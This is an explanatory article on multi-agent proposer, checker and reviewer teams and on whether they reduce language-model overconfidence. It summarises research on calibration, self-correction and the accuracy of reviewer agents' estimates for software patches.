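# Proposer, Checker and Reviewer Agents: Does Dividing the Work Reduce AI Overconfidence?

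## What are proposer, checker and reviewer agents, and what is overconfidence?

A proposer-checker-reviewer team is a group of AI agents that divide one task by role. The proposer produces the first answer, plan, proof or piece of code. The checker looks for specific defects in that work and reports them. The reviewer judges the work as a whole and accepts it, rejects it or sends it back. Developers build these teams hoping they will make fewer errors than a model working alone and be less confident in the errors that remain.

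A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's model. The context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can refer to while it writes. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI that can plan towards a goal, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings (for example, by creating files or delegating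 work to other agents) with little or no human oversight.

The same language model can power every agent in a team. The proposer and the checker then differ only in their instructions, their tools and the text in their context windows.

### One bug fix, three roles

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. One repair from those tests, to the online book catalogue Open Library, shows how the work is divided. The catalogue's search left out one kind of book identifier that it should have returned.

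The proposer receives the bug report and an editable copy of the repository (the project's files and their history). It returns a patch, which is a list of changed lines. Here the patch was a single line that added the missing identifier to the fields the search fetches by default. The proposer decides how to attempt the repair and when to stop, but someone else decides whether the patch goes into the product.

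The checker receives the bug report, the patch and the repository with the patch already applied. It usually starts in a fresh context, a new session that contains the work but not the conversation that produced it. It returns any defects it finds and their locations. In the Open Library case, the checker was told to find problems and could read files, search the code and look through the version history, but could not change anything or run the code. It found that a later function, which assembles the reply to the user, left out the new field, so the search would fetch the identifier and then drop it. A checker can make two kinds of error, which need to be counted separately. The miss rate is the share of wrong work that it passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of right work that it rejects.

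The reviewer receives the bug report, the patch and, in a full team, the checker's report. It returns a verdict, often with a probability that the patch works, and it alone may accept the patch, reject it or send it back to the proposer. Kaddour and colleagues ran their ordinary reviewing agent without a checker's report. For one patch that later failed, this agent saw a small, plausible change that matched the code for other identifiers, and estimated an 85 per cent chance of success. The agent that had looked for problems estimated 25 per cent.

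The researchers picked this example as an illustration, and changing the instructions moved the estimates much less across their 100 tasks. The example also shows that real systems mix the roles, since the problem-finding agent both listed defects and gave a probability.

### Debate and voting

In a debate, every agent has the same role. Each is both author and critic, and none has the authority to accept or reject the result. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a model answer a question independently, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to update its own, over several rounds. In one example, two copies calculated how many gems a treasure chest held, and one answered 225 while the other correctly answered 595. After reading the other's working, the first copy changed its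 answer to 560, and a round later to 595. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents, which ran on an early ChatGPT model, were rather "agreeable", so agreement at the end of a debate may be partly due to deference.

Voting also removes the step in which agents read each other's work. The developer samples one model several times and takes the most common answer, a method researchers call self-consistency. With one answer of 225 and one of 595, a vote would have tied. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Two patches for the same bug rarely match line for line, which is one reason software teams adopted the chain of roles instead.

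Du and colleagues published their design in May 2023. Qian, Liu and colleagues followed in July with *ChatDev* (2023), which modelled its agents on the jobs in a software firm. It split development into design, coding and testing and gave each subtask to a pair of agents. A reviewer read the code while a programmer revised it, and a separate stage ran the program. Each pair talked until it reached consensus, so the reviewer had no real power to reject the code. In August, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues published *MetaGPT* (2023), in which agents in five roles, from product manager to quality assurance engineer, worked in sequence and passed each other structured documents instead of chatting. The review stage in their first version overlooked errors, so they added a step in which the engineer agent ran its code against tests and, if it failed, tried again up to three times. Running code is an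 external check, meaning a test whose result does not depend on a model's opinion. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) still follows this pattern, with a tester agent that derives its tests directly from the user's requirements, runs them and reports the results.

### Fewer errors, and confidence that fits

Most people who build such a team want fewer wrong answers. Some also want it to be well calibrated, with stated confidence that fits the answers, so that they know which ones to recheck. A change can improve one of these and worsen the other, though progress on one is easily mistaken for progress on both. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.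 The models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 70 billion parameters and are small or superseded by now. All six became more accurate but worse calibrated. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, the smaller Gemma model's accuracy rose from 49 to 58 per cent, while the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 6 points to 42.

Overconfidence is the average stated probability of being right minus the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90 per cent confidence each time, and gets six right. Its overconfidence is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex reviewing agents gave patches an average 73 per cent chance of working. Only 35 per cent worked, so the agents were overconfident by 38 points.

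Lowering all ten figures to 60 per cent closes the gap, but a reader still cannot tell from them which four answers are wrong.

Calibration is a stricter matter than a correct average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with a weather forecaster. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast should match the average frequency of rain. A stronger one is that it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, on about 80 per cent of the days with an 80 per cent forecast, and so on for every figure. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sort the predictions into ten confidence bands of equal width, take the gap between confidence and accuracy inside each band, and average the gaps with more weight on the fuller bands:

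$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in band $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that band.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Many papers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower Brier scores are better, and they reflect both calibration and discrimination.

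The table applies these measures to the ten answers, six right and four wrong, under invented patterns of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 30 points | 30 points | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the right, 15% for the wrong | 0 | 12 points | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 99% for the right, 92% for the wrong | 36 points | 36 points | 1.0 | 0.34 |

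The bottom row has the worst calibration, yet a reviewer that accepted only answers above 95 per cent would pass all six correct answers and no others. The row with 60 per cent throughout is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer with enough past results can often fix calibration by rescaling the estimates. Rescaling doesn't improve discrimination if the answers stay in the same order, because AUROC depends only on that order. So when a team reports lower overconfidence than a single model, it matters whether AUROC also rose or every estimate merely fell.

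### Why a single model is overconfident

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, put much of the blame on grading. They argue that the first stage of training, on plain text, tends to leave a model well calibrated. They reprint a 2023 OpenAI chart for GPT-4, a model long superseded, which shows that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rates before reinforcement learning but matched them less well afterwards. Developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right therefore scores more on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

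Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $c$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and a model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering. It does better to abstain.

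*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof that every language model will produce false output on some input. If so, the sensible goal would be to manage and disclose errors. Kalai and colleagues offer a counterexample to the claim that falsehoods are inevitable. Their program has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are probably closer than they look, because a program is only bound to make errors if it must answer everything.

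The grading argument explains why a model answers when it could abstain, but not fully why it so often picks a high number when it must state its confidence. Human raters may be part of the reason. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward models used in later training inherit this preference. Apparent authorship also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models identical answers, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's. Average confidence was higher for answers in the model's own turn, by 18 points when the models gave a percentage and by 27 points when they chose from a scale of phrases such as "very high".

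Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, note that models usually state confidence between 80 and 100 per cent. Their own tests of three models, now superseded, show that this changes little with difficulty. Llama-3-70B got 90 per cent of high-school biology questions right, with an ECE of 2 points. On expert chemistry questions it got 31 per cent right, and its ECE was 51 points, because its stated confidence fell much less than its accuracy. Confidence also depends on how a model is asked to express it. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model faced cases in which it should have expressed uncertainty. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14 per cent of them when it answered in words and in 80 per cent when it had to give a number, which is a problem for anyone who wants a reviewer agent to return a probability.

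The model may nonetheless contain better information about whether it is right than its stated confidence conveys. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, that state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence did little better than chance on the same questions. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflated confidence to a small set of internal components that produce high confidence regardless of correctness. Adjusting only the ten most influential components improved calibration considerably. A stated confidence of 90 per cent from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, and also weak evidence of how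 much information the model contains about whether it is right.

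## Why might a separate checker catch errors that the author misses?

A checker that runs on the same model as the proposer has no extra knowledge, so there must be another reason if it catches errors that the proposer missed. Checking an answer may be easier than producing one. A model may also be more lenient with an error in its own earlier output than with the same error in someone else's. An instruction to find faults may draw the model's attention to details that an instruction to solve the problem does not, and a checker with a narrow task has fewer things to overlook. Researchers have tested the first two explanations fairly directly. The evidence on instructions is mixed, and the evidence on narrow tasks is only indirect.

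### Checking can be easier than producing

A completed Sudoku takes a minute to check and much longer to solve. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains this asymmetry for questions with a single right answer. Anyone who can produce that answer can check a candidate by comparing the two, but someone who can only check would have to try candidates one at a time until one passed. For long arguments, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly points out that the author must discover a whole chain of valid deductions, while the checker only has to confirm that the proposed chain is valid.

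Trained models can show the same pattern. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports experiments in which models learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles accurately but remained unable to generate them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start.

Recalling a fact is also harder than recognising it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. At intervals they asked each model to name the cure and to judge whether a given cure was correct. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could state them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify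 them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. One likely reason is that verifying a fact takes only a yes or a no, while naming a cure requires the model to produce the name piece by piece, and it can make a mistake at each piece.

This advantage disappears when the model has seen too little about the subject. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, both since superseded, about stock index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write far more about the stock market than about old lottery draws. The models could neither state nor recognise the numbers for the least documented events. With more coverage, they could recognise numbers that they couldn't state, and with even more, they could do both. They never fully reached that last stage with the lottery numbers for any year. A second agent on the same model therefore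 adds little when a claim depends on an obscure fact, unless it can look the fact up in a database or document.

A checker can also approve an outdated claim. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their small models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it alongside the new one. A checker with this defect could approve an obsolete claim copied from an old document, even though it would not write that claim itself.

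Checking can even be harder than proposing when a task has many acceptable answers. *Answer Matching* compares this to a dartboard, which is easier to hit when it is bigger, though its exact edge may still be hard to draw. A proposer that needs one working patch can choose a simple repair, but its checker has to judge any patch it receives, including a convoluted one that fails only in rare cases.

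The broadest comparison across tasks is *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 open models as both solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, which newer models have overtaken. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, as the theory predicts. But models gained little from checking their own answers on any of the tasks, so a model may check its own work poorly even when the task is easy to check in principle.

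### When models corrected themselves

Researchers initially hoped that simple instructions would enable a model to correct its own errors. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then used that feedback to answer again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this procedure on models that are now outdated. The table shows their percentage accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning).

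| Model and test | First answer | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed an answer that was already right. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. Without it, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The wrong options on CommonSenseQA often look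 relevant, so the request to review may also have pushed the model towards a different option.

However, the procedure tests more than checking, because the model had to find the error, propose a fix and answer again, and it could fail at any step. A separate checker that only reports errors doesn't change the proposer's answer, so the team can discard a false alarm before anyone acts on it.

*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) also found that self-correction lowered accuracy, and tried outside feedback as a remedy. It used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on ten tests. Self-correction lowered accuracy only slightly on GSM8K, from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent. On Colored Objects, which asks about the colours of things on a surface, accuracy fell from 66.1 to 28.3 per cent. On Penguins, which asks about a table of penguins,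 the model changed a right answer to a wrong one 37.0 per cent of the time.

In the peer-review version, several copies of the model each answered alone. Each copy then reviewed the others' solutions step by step and gave its comments a confidence score from 1 to 10. Every copy revised its answer using the reviews it received, and a majority vote decided the final answer. With three copies, this takes three answers, six reviews and three revisions. The method scored 83.2 per cent on GSM8K, 73.2 on Colored Objects and 79.5 on Penguins. The researchers counted the changes only on GSM8K and Penguins, and on both tests revisions now corrected more answers than they spoiled.

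Much of that improvement came from having several answers to choose between. On GSM8K, a majority vote without reviews scored 81.8 per cent, 6.5 points more than a single answer, while peer review gained 7.9 points. On Penguins, the vote scored 73.3 per cent, a gain of only 2.5 points compared with 8.7 for peer review, so the exchange of reviews and solutions seems to have contributed more there. The confidence scores helped on all six mathematics tests. On the other four tests, removing them made little difference and sometimes raised accuracy, perhaps because the model was more overconfident outside mathematics.

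### The same error in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it has the knowledge but does not apply it to its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by planting identical errors either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. In one example, the planted error was that 1 + 1 = 3. The model stopped without comment when the error was in its own turn, but explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message.

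Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own turn}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

If a model corrects 80 per cent of errors in the user's message but only 20 per cent of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 per cent. It was 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, two commercial models that have since been superseded. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because each model corrected many of the same errors when they seemed to come from someone else.

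Tsui suggests that passing work between agents may partly remove the blind spot, because a model's own errors become someone else's. This looks like a strong argument for a separate checker, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. The planted errors were not the models' own, and many were easy for the models to recognise. When Tsui took errors that models really had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, and the test does not show whether they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Still, a developer who gives a model's own mistakes to a second copy of it should expect a result nearer to these figures than to 64.5 per cent.

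The cause seems to lie partly in training. Tsui searched common instruction-tuning datasets for words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, and found that the typical example contained none. Training one small Llama model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error, without further training, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier work had improved self-correction without formally explaining why generating text would suppress a model's ability to detect errors in it.

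Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found related behaviour in *Self-Attribution Bias* when models rated code. They asked models to write patches for real software bugs and score each patch for correctness, then ran the project's tests to see which ones worked. When models rated patches in a fresh context, their scores separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The scores rose mainly for patches that didn't work, which a checker most needs to reject.

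In related tests on insecure code, telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, but the patch's position in the conversation mattered much more. The models rated other models' patches just as accurately in either position, so a trial that uses only other models' code would make a self-checking agent look better than it is, and a developer could easily miss the problem. An AUROC of 0.99 also leaves almost no room for improvement, so the failing patches in this set may have been unusually easy to recognise. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured a much smaller advantage for a fresh context, which was not statistically significant.

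### What reasoning models changed

Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and that reasoning often includes remarks such as "let me check". Tsui found that these reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B recovered from 12 per cent of planted errors in its own turn with reasoning switched off, and from 84 per cent with it switched on.

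Other measurements from 2025 are less encouraging. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of mathematics problems. They counted everything a model wrote after its first possible answer as reflection. Over 90 per cent of reflections changed neither the substance of the answer nor its correctness, and usually fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. Reflection made up 17 to 48 per cent of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after an answer fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting their format.

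The two sets of results are compatible. Tsui inserted errors into the model's work, and many of them were simple. Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after the model's first answer. By then it had often worked for a long time and may already have corrected its easier mistakes. The model has already failed to notice any errors that remain, and rereading its work gives it little new information.

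Training on reflection also seems to help mainly by improving the model's first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions with either one or six candidate answers. Training on the six-answer solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points. Almost all of that gain came from better first answers, while later corrections contributed 0.3 points.

An additional check by the same model may largely repeat work the proposer has already done. Lu and colleagues searched their models' solutions for signs of unprompted checking and found them in 96 per cent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained the least from a further check of their own answers. However, checking during the work doesn't remove a model's leniency towards finished work. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, letting a model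 reason for longer did not consistently reduce this bias. Those tests used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are no longer current.

### Instructions to find faults

A checker's instructions might matter even if the checker reads exactly what the proposer reads. An instruction to look for problems made a large difference in the Open Library repair, but a much smaller one across the full set of tasks.

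Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo three different instructions for reviewing its own answers, ranging from reporting any serious problems to verifying the answer and explaining the verdict. None of them improved accuracy. On GSM8K, the model scored 91.5 per cent without a review and between 88.0 and 91.0 per cent after one round, depending on the wording. On CommonSenseQA, its score fell from 84.0 per cent to between 74.5 and 81.5 per cent. Each test used 200 questions, so some of these differences amount to only a few answers. The instruction to verify the answer lowered GPT-4-Turbo's scores the least, but after one round it lowered Llama-2's score on CommonSenseQA the most, so it is hard to recommend one wording in general.

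Some reported benefits of fault-finding came from giving the checker requirements that the proposer had not been given. One earlier experiment asked a model to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given ideas. The first instruction did not clearly require every idea, but the later feedback instruction asked the model to look for missing ones. In Huang and colleagues' replication, self-correction raised coverage from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent. When they put the full requirement in the first instruction, the model reached 81.8 per cent before any self-correction, which then lowered coverage to 75.1 per cent. Before crediting the separate role for an improvement, a developer should therefore give the proposer the same requirements as the checker.

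More specific questions seem to help in some cases. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* describes a test that stopped models after their first wrong answer and asked them to identify what had caused the failure, consider alternatives and change their strategy. These requests could improve self-correction that had previously failed, but the experiment did not show which one was responsible. The test used only answers known to be wrong, so it could not measure how often the same requests would lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Xu and colleagues' peer-review experiment also offers some support, since copies of a model that exchanged only reviews did better than copies that exchanged only solutions on eight of the ten tests.

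### Narrow remits

The argument for giving a checker one kind of defect to find is that it can't spend all its effort on another kind. No experiment described here tests this directly. The nearest evidence is that a general review catches some types of error more often than others. Song planted five errors, each of a different type, in each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and asked models for a broad review. In a fresh session, the model that had written the material (Claude Opus 4.6, according to Song's logs) found 48 per cent of the factual errors and 37 per cent of the internal contradictions, but only 19 per cent of the missing functions and 13 per cent of the places where the work failed to allow for its operating context.

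A checker assigned only to missing functions might find more of them, but this reviewer may have missed them for other reasons. A checker needs to know what the user asked for to notice that a function is missing, and this reviewer saw only the finished work. But GPT-5.4, which did see the original request, found just 21 per cent. Some omissions may be hard for these models to detect, and a narrower task would then help little. The percentages are approximate because a program matched the reports to the planted errors and Song did not check the matches by hand.

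### What approval does to accuracy and confidence

Whatever makes a checker useful, its value to the team depends on how many wrong answers it stops and how many right ones it lets through. Suppose the proposer is right with probability $p$, and the checker has a miss rate $m$ and a false alarm rate $f$. A share $p(1-f)$ of all answers is right and accepted, while a share $(1-p)m$ is wrong and accepted. Accuracy among accepted answers is therefore

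$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)m}$$

The table applies the formula to 100 answers, with a checker that misses 30 per cent of wrong work and rejects 10 per cent of right work.

| | Proposer right 60% of the time | Proposer right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 54 | 27 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 21 |
| Accuracy among accepted answers | 82% | 56% |
| Overconfidence if approved answers state 97% | 15 points | 41 points |

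Accuracy improves a good deal in both columns, but approval does not justify 97 per cent confidence in either. In a simpler form of the formula, approval multiplies the odds of being right by $(1-f)/m$, which is 0.9/0.3 = 3 here. A proposer that is right 60 per cent of the time starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 and ends with 4.5 to 1. To justify 97 per cent confidence with the same false alarm rate, the checker could miss only about 4 per cent of wrong answers from this proposer, and only about 1 per cent from the proposer that is right 30 per cent of the time.

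When $m$ equals $1-f$, the checker is as likely to accept wrong work as right work, so its approval is no evidence that the work is right. This happens, for example, when two agents are asked for a lottery number that neither has learned. Such a checker can still look accurate. If 90 per cent of the answers are right, a checker that accepts everything gives the correct verdict 90 per cent of the time but stops no errors.

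Lu and colleagues call the rise in accuracy among accepted answers the verifier gain, which is 22 points in the left column and 26 in the right. They tested whether it predicts the results when a proposer keeps trying until the checker accepts. Across 144 pairings of models, the predictions improved as the limit rose from three attempts to ten. The gain in the right column assumes that the checker works equally well on both sets of tasks, but tasks that are hard to solve are often hard to check as well. The miss rate also depends on which model wrote the answer. In the same study, stronger solvers were more likely to pass wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family.

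A filter can reduce overconfidence without removing it. If the proposer that is right 60 per cent of the time originally stated 90 per cent confidence, it was overconfident by 30 points. Answers that the checker approves are right 82 per cent of the time, so stating 97 per cent confidence in them is overconfident by 15 points, and keeping the original 90 per cent is overconfident by 8. Confidence of 82 per cent would match the accuracy, but a developer can calculate that figure only with measurements of both the proposer and the checker on similar tasks.

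## Can a reviewing agent tell how likely the work is to be right?

A developer without measurements of past performance might ask the reviewer to estimate the probability that a patch will work. Kaddour and colleagues tested how good such estimates are on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote patches, and another agent running on the same model estimated each patch's chance of success. Because both agents used the same model, the researchers could change what the reviewer read without also changing its ability.

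| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| ECE, estimate before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, bug-finding review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, estimate before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
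| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The ordinary reviewers expected at least twice as many patches to work as did. Their estimates barely separated working patches from failing ones, and most of Gemini's were close to 100 per cent whatever the outcome. The errors were mainly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of estimates for failing patches were 70 per cent or higher, while only 11 per cent of estimates for working patches were below 30 per cent.

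### Before, during and after the work

The agent that gave an estimate before the work read the task and the unmodified repository. The researchers did not let it change or run code, so that it would judge the difficulty of the task rather than rely on a partial solution of its own. The ordinary reviewer also had the patch, yet the estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models. These differences could easily be due to chance. Claude's estimates had an AUROC of 0.64 before the work (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after it (0.42 to 0.67).

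Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch shifts the reviewer's attention from the difficulty of the task to the look of the code. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before any work began, the agent gave a 45 per cent chance of success. It said the biggest risk was that the patch writer would have to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, without an outside reference. The reviewer that read the finished patch found the logic sound and gave it an 82 per cent chance, but the patch failed. A patch with the wrong name would look as tidy as one with the right name, so reading it does little to show whether the name is right.

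The researchers also collected estimates at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through each attempt. Confidence usually fell as the work went on. GPT's average dropped from 67 to 47 per cent, and Claude's from 58 to 17 per cent, which is below its true success rate. But confidence fell on both successful and unsuccessful attempts, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points. Claude's confidence fell more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though it solved only 22 tasks.

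Agents in other settings rank their own work much better at the end. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models search the web to answer difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. Their average AUROC was no more than 0.60 halfway through, but 0.85 at the final step. The agents often changed their line of search, so their earlier confidence concerned a path they later dropped. Three of these models also worked on command-line tasks, where their final AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87.

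These agents were judging their own work and had seen web pages or the output of their commands, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read the code. That evidence may explain the better ranking, although the tasks and models also differed. The agents were still not well calibrated. In the web searches, their final stated confidence averaged 65 per cent, but about 31 per cent of attempts succeeded.

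### The instruction to find bugs

The ordinary reviewer had to assess the patch and estimate the chance that it was correct. In the bug-finding version, Kaddour and colleagues told the agent that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps. It had to explore the surrounding code and report any problems it found before giving an estimate.

This lowered the expected calibration error for every model, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failing patches that the agents rated at least 70 per cent likely to be correct fell from 72 to 45 per cent. The agents were still overconfident by 26 points for GPT, 40 for Gemini and 20 for Claude.

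The bug-finding reviews also took more work, averaging 23.4 steps and $0.52 each, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for ordinary reviews. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the change came from the wording and how much from the extra reading.

### Better information or a gloomier reviewer?

Telling a reviewer to find faults can reduce its overconfidence with or without making it better at telling working patches from failing ones. Suppose the reviewer would ordinarily give a working patch an 80 per cent chance of being right and a failing patch a 70 per cent chance. If the instruction lowers these estimates to 60 and 50 per cent, the reviewer is less confident but no better at telling the patches apart, but if it lowers them to 75 and 40 per cent, the reviewer distinguishes them better.

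To check which of these had happened, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted the bug-finding estimate from the ordinary one for each patch. They then compared the average drop for patches that worked with the average drop for patches that failed.

| | Drop on working patches | Drop on failing patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
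| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the instruction had the same effect on both groups. GPT's reviewer gave lower estimates overall, and its AUROC did not improve. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on the failing patches than on the passing ones, and their AUROC rose. This would be expected if their estimates had become more informative, but neither difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level, so both could be due to chance.

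An agent's ECE can improve even when it can barely tell right work from wrong. For estimates made three quarters of the way through the work, GPT's ECE was 0.19 and Claude's was 0.21, both better than after the bug-finding review, but their AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.52, close to guessing.

Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work raised GPT's AUROC to 0.68, its best result, but gave an ECE of 0.44. Taking the lower of the two gave an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57. The best choice depends on whether a developer wants to rank patches for human attention or to read each estimate as a probability.

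### Rescaling the estimates

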